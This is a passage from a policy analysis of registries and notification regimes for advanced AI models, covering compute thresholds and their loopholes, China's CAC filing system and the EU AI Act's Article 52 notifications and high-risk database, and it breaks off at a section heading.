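Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, since a developer who used less compute would generally get a weaker model. But better training methods can produce a stronger model with less compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to new reinforcement learning methods, which let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance.

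Epoch AI's 2025 list estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, OpenAI's best public model in August 2025 fell below the 10^26 FLOP legal threshold that New York, California and South Korea have since adopted, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the model could have been above it. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because developers would return to larger runs once they had learned to use the new methods at scale.

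Compute can also overstate capability. xAI trained Grok 4 on about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have put it at the top of a registry ranked by compute, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Distillation can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, which can then approach the larger model's abilities with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch might then need only 5 × 10^25. They also describe model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again and saves between 20% and 76%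 of the compute.

They recommend that regulators adjust the count for these savings. The adjustment would be hard to apply fairly. If an office multiplied every distilled model's compute by ten, a modest model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the EU's threshold, whether or not it had gained much from its teacher. The December 2025 version of New York's law directly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as JD Supra described, but legislators left this out of the amended definitions.

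A developer can also use more compute when running a model instead of when training it, for example by having the model write out long chains of reasoning or try many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer can usually make up for about a hundred times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes match one trained with 10^26. Every answer needs the extra compute, which makes this a poor way to serve millions of customers. That would matter less to someone who needed only a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in a bank's software.

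Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to also take into account inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training. But nobody knows before training how much compute users will use for each answer, and with open-weight models the developer never finds out. A threshold that included inference compute would lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that a company can estimate it in advance.

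Two companies might also split the training of a model. One could train it with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sell the weights to another, which adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Under New York's definition, compute from both stages counts, so the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP makes the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that a "person" has used or intends to use. On a literal reading, neither company qualifies, because neither has used 10^26 FLOP itself.

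New York partly closes this gap by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". That should catch two firms that planned the split together. It would probably miss a company that downloads an open-weight model and improves it without any contact with the original developer. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have missed this case, because its separate trigger for fine-tuning applied only to models already covered. Lawmakers could fix the problem by attributing the total from all stages to whoever completes the last one.

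Finally, outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Developers of many leading models no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute, and Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For some of the others, it infers compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's notification threshold of 10^25. A regulator relying on that estimate would have asked the developer why it had not notified the EU.

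Public information about the largest training runs is also limited. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet in the second half of 2026, it still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped releasing the figures. Compulsory filings would show which explanation is right, because developers know how much compute they used.

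### Moving the threshold

Most of these laws allow for some revision of the threshold. The European Commission can amend its figure through secondary legislation. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's office must publish annual reports from 2028, which may recommend amendments. Capabilities change within months, so a procedure that needs a new statute is likely to lag behind them.

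Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also disputed. Better algorithms get more capability from each operation, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Research may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers smaller firms that find compliance harder.

The EU threshold already looks low by the standards of a large developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* calculates that a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about twice the EU threshold and estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025.

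Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that adjusts automatically. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would identify the largest model to date, and developers would have to register any new model within a factor of ten of it. This would keep the number of new entries at about 15 a year. If Grok 4 were the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model would qualify on pre-training alone.

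The weakness of a relative threshold is that one company's training run would change every other company's duties. After a run of 10^28 FLOP, a model trained with 8 × 10^26 would no longer have to register, although it would be just as dangerous as before. A relative threshold makes sense for tracking the frontier, but a fixed one is safer for finding models that can do a particular kind of harm. A regulator could require registration when a model passes either threshold, but the list of registered models would then keep growing.

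### Adding revenue, capability or official judgement

A revenue test exempts smaller firms from the heavier requirements. In California, a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, while one with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full risk framework, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

A revenue test gives poor early warning. Revenue measures sales, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no product could train a frontier model without registering in New York. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that grew from $400 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029. New York's original test of $100 million spent on training compute would have caught both companies sooner. It resembles the research-spending test that Ball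 and Ramakrishnan propose, which measures what a developer is trying to build.

California's legislators acknowledged in a finding in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). They may pose that risk soon. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If a capability is dangerous enough to justify registration at a large company, an authority would presumably want to know when a smaller company reaches it half a year later.

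Capability tests can cover efficient and distilled models that a fixed compute threshold misses. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill dropped this test. Developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and they could have disagreed with officials about which benchmarks mattered.

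Heim and Koessler accept that capability is the better guide to risk, but say regulators need a first filter they can apply easily and early. They make the same objection to "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms but is much harder to measure. They suggest combining training compute with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. For a registry, the sensible combination is a compute trigger that applies when a run is planned and a capability trigger that applies whenever a test later shows a dangerous ability. The compute trigger would give early notice of most large models, and the capability trigger would bring in the rest late, but perhaps still before release.

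The remaining option is to let officials designate individual models. The European Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that warrant the same treatment as models above it, while New York's definitions include no similar power. Designation could cover a distilled model, a shared run or an unusually efficient design without a new formula for each, but officials would first have to notice the model. Epoch AI found candidates for its list by searching public leaderboards for models that scored as well as known large ones. A regulator could do the same with a small staff, but the search would miss models that companies keep for internal use.

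## China's filing of algorithms and generative AI services

China has the oldest compulsory filing system for AI, and it does not use a compute threshold. Since March 2022, companies have had to file algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, if they use them in services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The same test now applies to chatbots and image generators. A company must therefore file a small model behind a chatbot with millions of users, but not a far more powerful model that only its own staff use.

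### One trigger in three regulations

The provisions on algorithmic recommendation came first and deal mainly with systems that choose videos, rank search results or dispatch delivery drivers. But they already covered algorithms that generate content, as the English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster shows (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", neither of which the provisions define. Regulators must grade services by these properties and by the number of users, the kind of content, the importance of the data and the degree of interference in what users do, none of which measures how capable a model is.

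The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Both the company offering such a service and the company supplying its technology must file, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun. One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and website and again as the technical supporter of products for business clients, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers about the filing system between April and June 2024.

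The interim measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. An earlier draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final version limits this duty to services that meet the public-opinion test. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

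The change from the draft made less difference than it might seem. Bit Wise found that officials generally applied the public-opinion test to all public-facing generative AI, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

### Three procedures

A company with a new chatbot usually has to file both its algorithm and its service, which Chinese lawyers call "dual filing". A company that builds an application on another firm's filed model can often use a lighter procedure, which Chinese officials call *dengji* (registration) to distinguish it from *beian* (filing).

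| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of services that meet the public-opinion test, and suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Companies offering the public their own model or a substantially altered one | Companies whose product directly calls a filed model |
| Office | National CAC | Provincial office, then national CAC | Local office |
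| When | Within 10 working days of launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| What | Details of the provider and algorithm; a self-assessment | Self-assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and a test account | Operator, model used, service offered and safety measures |
| Duration | Up to 30 working days | About two months on average in Beijing | No limit in the CAC's notice |
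| Made public | A short entry and a filing number | The service and its filing number | The application and its launch number |

Algorithm filing is mostly a formality. The provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, say that these filings go to the national CAC. If the documents are complete, the authority must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If any are missing or incomplete, it must explain the refusal within the same period. The provider has 10 working days to report a change and 20 to cancel the entry after closing the service.

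Officials first warn a company that fails to file and order it to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum is roughly $14,000, about what New York would fine a company for a two-week delay. Companies that use false documents to obtain a filing lose it and, in serious cases, face the same fine.

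**Generative AI service filing** is much harder than algorithm filing, although this is barely apparent from the interim measures. They require a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and refer back to the 2022 rules on algorithm filing. Bit Wise found that, in practice, the CAC had built a second procedure alongside the old one. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

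The company writes a security self-assessment and attaches its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial office a test account so officials can use the model before the public does. If they dislike its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that these offices only forwarded the documents to the national CAC. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC hired outside agencies. Practice may have differed between provinces.

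The whole process can take months. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-to-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That average can include much longer cases, and Bit Wise warned that some companies might spend a long time in the cycle of testing and adjustment.

**Application registration** covers products that call a filed model directly, through an API or otherwise. The lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") that the local office mainly wants to know who runs the application, which model it calls, what it does and how the operator keeps it safe. The application must then display the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on its product page.

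This lighter procedure also gives developers a commercial reason to file. A company that builds on a filed model can register its application locally, while one that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers usually must complete the full filing. McKernon and colleagues propose customer checks meant to have a similar effect.

Zhu and Lü say that a company does not normally need a new service filing to write its own prompts for a filed model, connect the model to its documents or build it into a workflow. Substantial training or restructuring can require a new filing, but public rules do not specify how much fine-tuning would. Zhu and Lü suggest considering whether the weights or, materially, the model's abilities have changed, and who controls the model and is responsible for its output. These factors are sensible, but they leave more to official judgement than the 20% margin that McKernon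 and colleagues propose for new versions.

### Whether filing amounts to licensing

Bit Wise quotes two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about how much power the service filing gives the government. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who had seen many firms register their security assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

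The 2022 provisions support Zhang's reading, since they direct officials to accept a complete filing. But several lawyers said in interviews that officials test a model repeatedly before letting it go online, which supports Sheehan's reading. One pointed out that a company cannot strictly fail, because it can adjust the model and try again. That makes little commercial difference if the product has to stay offline in the meantime.

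For public chatbots, the service filing works as a licence even though the law does not call it one. The evidence for this comes from anonymous lawyers in 2024, whose accounts conflicted on other details, but officials have since enforced the duty to file. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI and made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets. Zhu and Lü describe a company that put a filed model's question-answering feature into its own product and assumed the developer's filing was enough. Local inspectors decided that the product needed its own filing or registration and required the company to correct the omission.

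By the end of the campaign's first phase, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing. The interim measures also let officials suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Suspension is probably a stronger threat to a large company than the fine for a missing algorithm filing.

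### How many services and applications are on file

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its latest count on November 20 in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By October 31, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications or functions, including 133 services and 224 applications or functions added in September and October.

| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
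|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are the CAC's, as reported by Cui (2025) in China Daily, except for the 105 registrations. That number is the 2025 total minus that year's additions, both taken from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April 2026 counts are from Zhu and Lü.

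Filings and registrations increased faster after the enforcement campaign began. From January to April 2026, companies completed an average of about 30 service filings and 24 application registrations a month. Over the next six months, they averaged about 63 filings and 71 registrations a month. The campaign probably led companies to file or register some products that were already online, though the number of new AI products may have been rising anyway.

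The increase also makes it less clear how closely officials examine each model. In the first year of the interim measures, companies completed about 190 service filings, and a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up. The CAC was considering limiting thorough review to a smaller group of high-risk models. In August 2024, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies. At the pace of September and October 2026, the CAC would accept about 800 services a year, more than four times the first-year total. Either its testing capacity has grown greatly or the average review has become lighter, but the published counts do not show which.

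The CAC does not publish unsuccessful or unfinished filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it asks for changes. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 large models and that about 45% had completed a filing. Some of the others may never have been submitted, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may not have meant to put them online.

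### What the entries and forms contain

Outsiders first saw the registry's contents in August 2022, when the CAC published 30 algorithm filings from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that a typical entry was a single page with six short answers. The social media company Weibo, for example, said it compiled its list of popular searches by adding search, discussion and sharing popularity, then multiplying the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du observe that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this description.

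Screenshots in the manual that companies used to complete the forms showed that the CAC collected much more than it published. Companies had to name every open-source and self-built dataset they had used for training and give its source. They also had to report whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The manual also listed sections on the algorithm's strategy and on its risks and how the company prevented them, but did not show the questions in them.

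The Chinese form includes the names of data sources, which McKernon and colleagues left out of their design. But Sheehan and Du could not tell how demanding the self-assessment was, and they found no sign that companies had to hand over their code or give officials direct access to the algorithms.

The known forms and attachments are less useful for comparing frontier models. The screenshots Sheehan and Du describe and the attachments Bit Wise lists do not cover training compute, parameter count, computing hardware or the protection of model weights. The full forms are not public, so they may cover these topics, and inspectors can ask for more. The interim measures require providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request and to give technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

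Information is also of limited use to officials who cannot interpret it. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still saw value in the registry, because the CAC could use even a rough inventory to learn what it did not know and as a basis for later demands. The later development of service filing fits that prediction, since within two years of the first one-page entries, regulators were testing chatbots before launch.

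### What the system can show about frontier capability

The number of services filed in China is about 16 times the number of models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning expected worldwide by the end of 2026. An official tracking frontier models would have to find the few relevant entries among hundreds of ordinary chatbots and industry tools, with no published compute figures to sort them by.

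The system's main strength is that Chinese officials can query a model themselves before the public can use it, which officials could not do under the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues. Chinese officials could in principle check whether the model helps with carrying out a cyberattack or designing a pathogen.

No official document describes the known tests, but every insider whom Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be their main concern. The attachments also suggest this, since a list of blocked keywords controls what a model will discuss and doesn't measure how well it can reason or write code. The interim measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, separatism or terrorism. A model could pass such tests by refusing the right questions or fail by answering them badly, regardless of how capable it is.

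Convergence Analysis concludes that the registry is mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the political and social aims of the Chinese Communist Party. This conclusion fits the filing trigger and the known tests well. The registry could still have a wider use, because the CAC could add questions about dangerous capabilities to tests it already runs, without negotiating access with each company. Officials would need different expertise to write those questions and judge the answers, and evidence that they have it is lacking.

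Four kinds of development can escape the registry or leave little trace in it:

- **Internal use.** A company could use a powerful model to write its own software or automate its research without filing it, because the interim measures apply only to services for the public. Zhu and Lü confirm that a tool open only to employees normally needs neither filing nor registration.
- **Open weights.** The measures regulate services, and a developer that only publishes weights for others to download may not be providing one. The company that later runs the model for the Chinese public usually has to file. The CAC might therefore first hear of the model from a customer, after anyone could have copied it.
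- **Launches abroad.** The duty covers the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas or concentrate on business customers while they wait for a filing.
- **Upgrades.** A service can keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. For September and October 2026, the CAC announced a change to just one filed service. Companies almost certainly upgraded many more than that, so the announcements probably cover only certain changes, such as a new name or owner.

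These gaps are smaller for a company that also runs a popular chatbot. DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, had a service on file by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The CAC therefore knew whom to contact at the company and had probably tested at least one version of the model. It would not necessarily know about a stronger model that DeepSeek was still training or using only internally.

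For a new public service, officials see the model before release, but usually after the developer has finished most of the training. A two-month review therefore gives the CAC some warning of what the public will soon be able to use, but no notice of the training run itself, which the revoked US order provided.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The system has recently expanded to more kinds of product. In July 2026, the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence, in a notice reproduced in Wangxin Beijing's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Apple's entry shows that the filing duty applies to foreign companies and to models that run on the user's device. Both matter for coverage, though a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be at the frontier.

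Interim measures on human-like interactive AI services also took effect that month, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. One such service is among the new filings in the CAC's November notice. These changes fit the existing system, in which a service attracts regulators' attention because of how it affects its users.

On November 9, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) replaced its separate websites for algorithm and blockchain filings with a single system that also handles generative AI and deep synthesis. The CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) presents the change as a way to standardise filing and make it easier for companies to submit information and for the public to look it up. If the new system links a company's algorithm and service entries, officials could more easily see which products depend on the same model. The notice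 contains no commitment to link them and no new requirement to report compute or capabilities.

Neither of the CAC's November notices mentions frontier risk, and no known change to the filing procedures has added a test for dangerous capabilities. Legislators could still add one. Merits & Tree reported in July 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, wanted to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could require companies to report models before offering any public service, which the interim measures do not require.

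## The European Union's model notifications and its database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act created two separate records that people often confuse. Under Article 52, developers notify the European Commission of their most capable general-purpose models. These notifications are the EU's nearest equivalent to a frontier model registry. Articles 49 and 71 provide for a database of AI systems with sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. Inclusion in the database depends on a system's purpose, so a simple program that sorts job applications can need an entry. Even a very powerful model doesn't need one until someone builds it into a system for one of the listed purposes.

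### What a provider tells the Commission

The Act calls a developer that puts a model on the EU market under its own name a "provider", wherever the company is based. A provider must notify the Commission of any general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this class includes every general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must give notice within two weeks after the model meets the condition for this class "or it becomes known that it will be met".

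The notification can be very short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this means, in particular, the compute estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how the provider made it. Unlike the filing that McKernon and colleagues propose, the notification gives the Commission little more than the developer's identity and the size of the run, which do not show what the model can do.

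Other documents fill part of this gap. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what companies send to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure online platform, including reports of serious incidents and the safety frameworks and model reports described in the EU's voluntary code of practice. Providers must also keep technical documentation on a model's architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The notification is therefore most useful for showing the office which company to ask for information and roughly when.

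Article 52 does not require a company to wait for a reply before it trains or releases the model. Under China's service filing, by contrast, a chatbot usually stays offline until officials accept it.

The duty covers only general-purpose models. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. They exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as those trained solely to play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably be excluded for the same reason, even if its training run were very large. The revoked US order, by contrast, set a separate, lower threshold for such models. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from the duty.

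### When the compute estimate is due

Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, notes that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance. The guidelines tell providers to estimate the total computing power before the large pre-training run starts.

Suppose a company calculates on March 1 that a run starting in April will bring a model to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It should notify the Commission by March 15, before training begins. A second company plans a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sends nothing because this is below the threshold. Under the guidelines, it should still track its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. If it decides in the autumn to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25, and it has two weeks from when it knows this to notify the Commission.

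The guidelines also define a single model as starting with the large pre-training run and including all later changes by the same provider, before or after release. This avoids the need for a rule like the 20% one that McKernon and colleagues proposed for new versions, but it makes monitoring harder. A company could spend a year improving a model it had already notified the Commission about, and make it far better at finding software flaws, without having to submit a new notification under Article 52. The provider would still have to update its documentation and keep assessing the model's risks, so the AI Office could learn of the improvement that way.

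A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A firm that downloaded an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and added 3 × 10^25 would have used exactly a third, so it would not have to notify. The EU rule is still clearer than New York's definitions on this case, because it sets a point at which the second company must notify.

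### The exclusion for research before release

Early notification seems to conflict with Article 2(8) of the Act. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act excludes from its scope "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. Training a model is a development activity, so a company could argue that it need not notify the Commission until release.

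The text better supports the Commission's reading. Article 52 refers to a condition that a model *will* meet, and the recital refers to the time before training ends. If the duty began only at release, those words would matter mainly for models that were already on sale and still growing. The two articles are also compatible if the exclusion leaves a company free to develop its model but does not excuse it from telling the Commission about a model it plans to put on the European market.

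That solution depends on what the company intends. According to the FAQ, providers must notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that has announced a European launch clearly must notify, while one that never means to offer the model in Europe is not its provider under the Act and need not. A company that has not decided, or says it has not, might start a very large run as research, choose a European release eight months later and notify the Commission only then. Officials would face the same problem of proving intent as under New York's definition.

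Internal use raises a similar problem. The FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. This could cover a model that runs a company's customer support behind the scenes, but much less clearly covers one that engineers in California use for six months to help design its successor. A developer in that position would probably also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

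A company might also keep a large model to itself and release a smaller one distilled from it. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they define "model" broadly for that reason. The Commission could argue that the two are the same model, so that releasing the small one places both on the market, though the company would contest this.

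The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Until it does, the notice before training depends on the Commission's reading and on companies' willingness to follow it. Companies have some reason to follow it, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

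### Arguing a model out of the class

When notifying, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite crossing the threshold. The usual argument would be that the model's capabilities fall well short of the leading models', since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

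To make this case, the provider should submit its benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. The guidelines also strongly advise it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques, and the tools and length of text the model should be able to handle. Oddly, a developer that accepts its model is at the frontier can send the Commission just a compute figure and an explanation of the arithmetic, which is much less technical detail than a developer that considers its model ordinary sends.

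The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Rebutting the presumption should therefore become easier as the frontier advances. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used about one fortieth of Grok 4's training compute, and the developers of many other models above the threshold could make a similar argument. Rebuttal is still difficult, because the provider carries the burden of proof and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

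A company cannot leave the class by pointing to safety measures, such as training its model to refuse dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the underlying risk remains and the company still has to manage it. This rule is sensible for a monitoring instrument, since users can sometimes get around refusals and a government would want to know about the capability either way.

Sending arguments does not suspend the provider's other duties, such as evaluations and cybersecurity. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a provider with a good case could spend months complying with rules that turn out not to apply to it.

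Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading. This is particularly important for rebuttals that relied on forecasts. A company that predicted mediocre scores before training must go back to the Commission if the finished model scores very well, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

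### Designation, reassessment and the published list

The Commission can also put a model in the class itself. It has two ways of doing this, with different consequences for the provider.

If a provider does not notify the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the condition, so the provider gains no legal advantage by staying silent. The Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify.

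The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts who advise it. The criteria, in the Act's Annex XIII, include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. In these cases, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, which is fair to a company that had no reason to think its model qualified.

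A provider whose model the Commission designated on the criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. A provider whose model crossed the compute threshold makes its arguments with the notification, and Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for reassessing that model later. The list could therefore fill up with old models, such as ones that were at the frontier in 2026 and are unremarkable by 2029.

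Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of the models in the class is published and kept up to date. It sets no date for the first version and does not specify what information the list must include about each model, so names alone would suffice, without compute figures, notification dates or the reasons for a designation. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, which would be a good reason to leave out a model still in training that the company may not have announced. The public list is therefore likely to lag behind what the AI Office knows, even if the Commission updates it promptly.

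Any list will also be missing older models until at least the summer of 2027, unless their providers notify the Commission early. The duty to notify began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### The database of high-risk systems

The second record covers AI systems, the finished products people use, rather than the models inside them. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Before selling a system for one of the listed purposes, or putting it into service, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database that the Commission runs. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use.

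Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude for itself that a system in these areas is not high-risk if the system does only minor work, such as sorting incoming documents or preparing material for a person who makes the decision. The provider must still register, but with a shorter entry.

| Case | Main contents of the entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Provider's contacts; the system's name, purpose, inputs and basic logic; whether it is still on sale, and in which countries; any certificate; the provider's declaration that it meets the Act's requirements; usually the instructions for use | The public |
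| System its provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider's contacts; the system's name and purpose; the exemption that the provider relies on; whether it is still on sale | The public |
| Use by a public authority | The authority's contacts; a link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | The public |
| Biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where police or border authorities are the users | A shorter version of the entries above | The Commission and certain national authorities |
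| Critical infrastructure | A registration at national level | Outside the EU database |

The public also cannot see entries for tests in real-world conditions unless the provider agrees. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can count as high-risk under a different annex, but Article 49 does not require the provider to register it.

This database is useful to citizens. A rejected job applicant, for example, could look up the program an employer used and read what it is supposed to do. But the database is almost no help in tracking frontier capabilities, because it has no fields for training compute, test results for dangerous capabilities or the name of the general-purpose model inside the system.

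The missing model name would matter most if the AI Office discovered a serious flaw in a notified model and wanted to know at once which recruitment tools and benefit systems depended on it. An extra field for the model's name would connect the two records and require almost no effort from providers, who already know which model they are using.

The 2026 amendments will make some systems easier to connect to their underlying models. They give the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, so one office will deal with both the model and the product. Commission staff had estimated that their version of this change would cover at least 230 systems, plus up to 100 more inside large online platforms. National authorities, who do not receive the model notifications, will generally still supervise products that small firms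 build on another company's model.

### The dispute over systems that providers consider exempt

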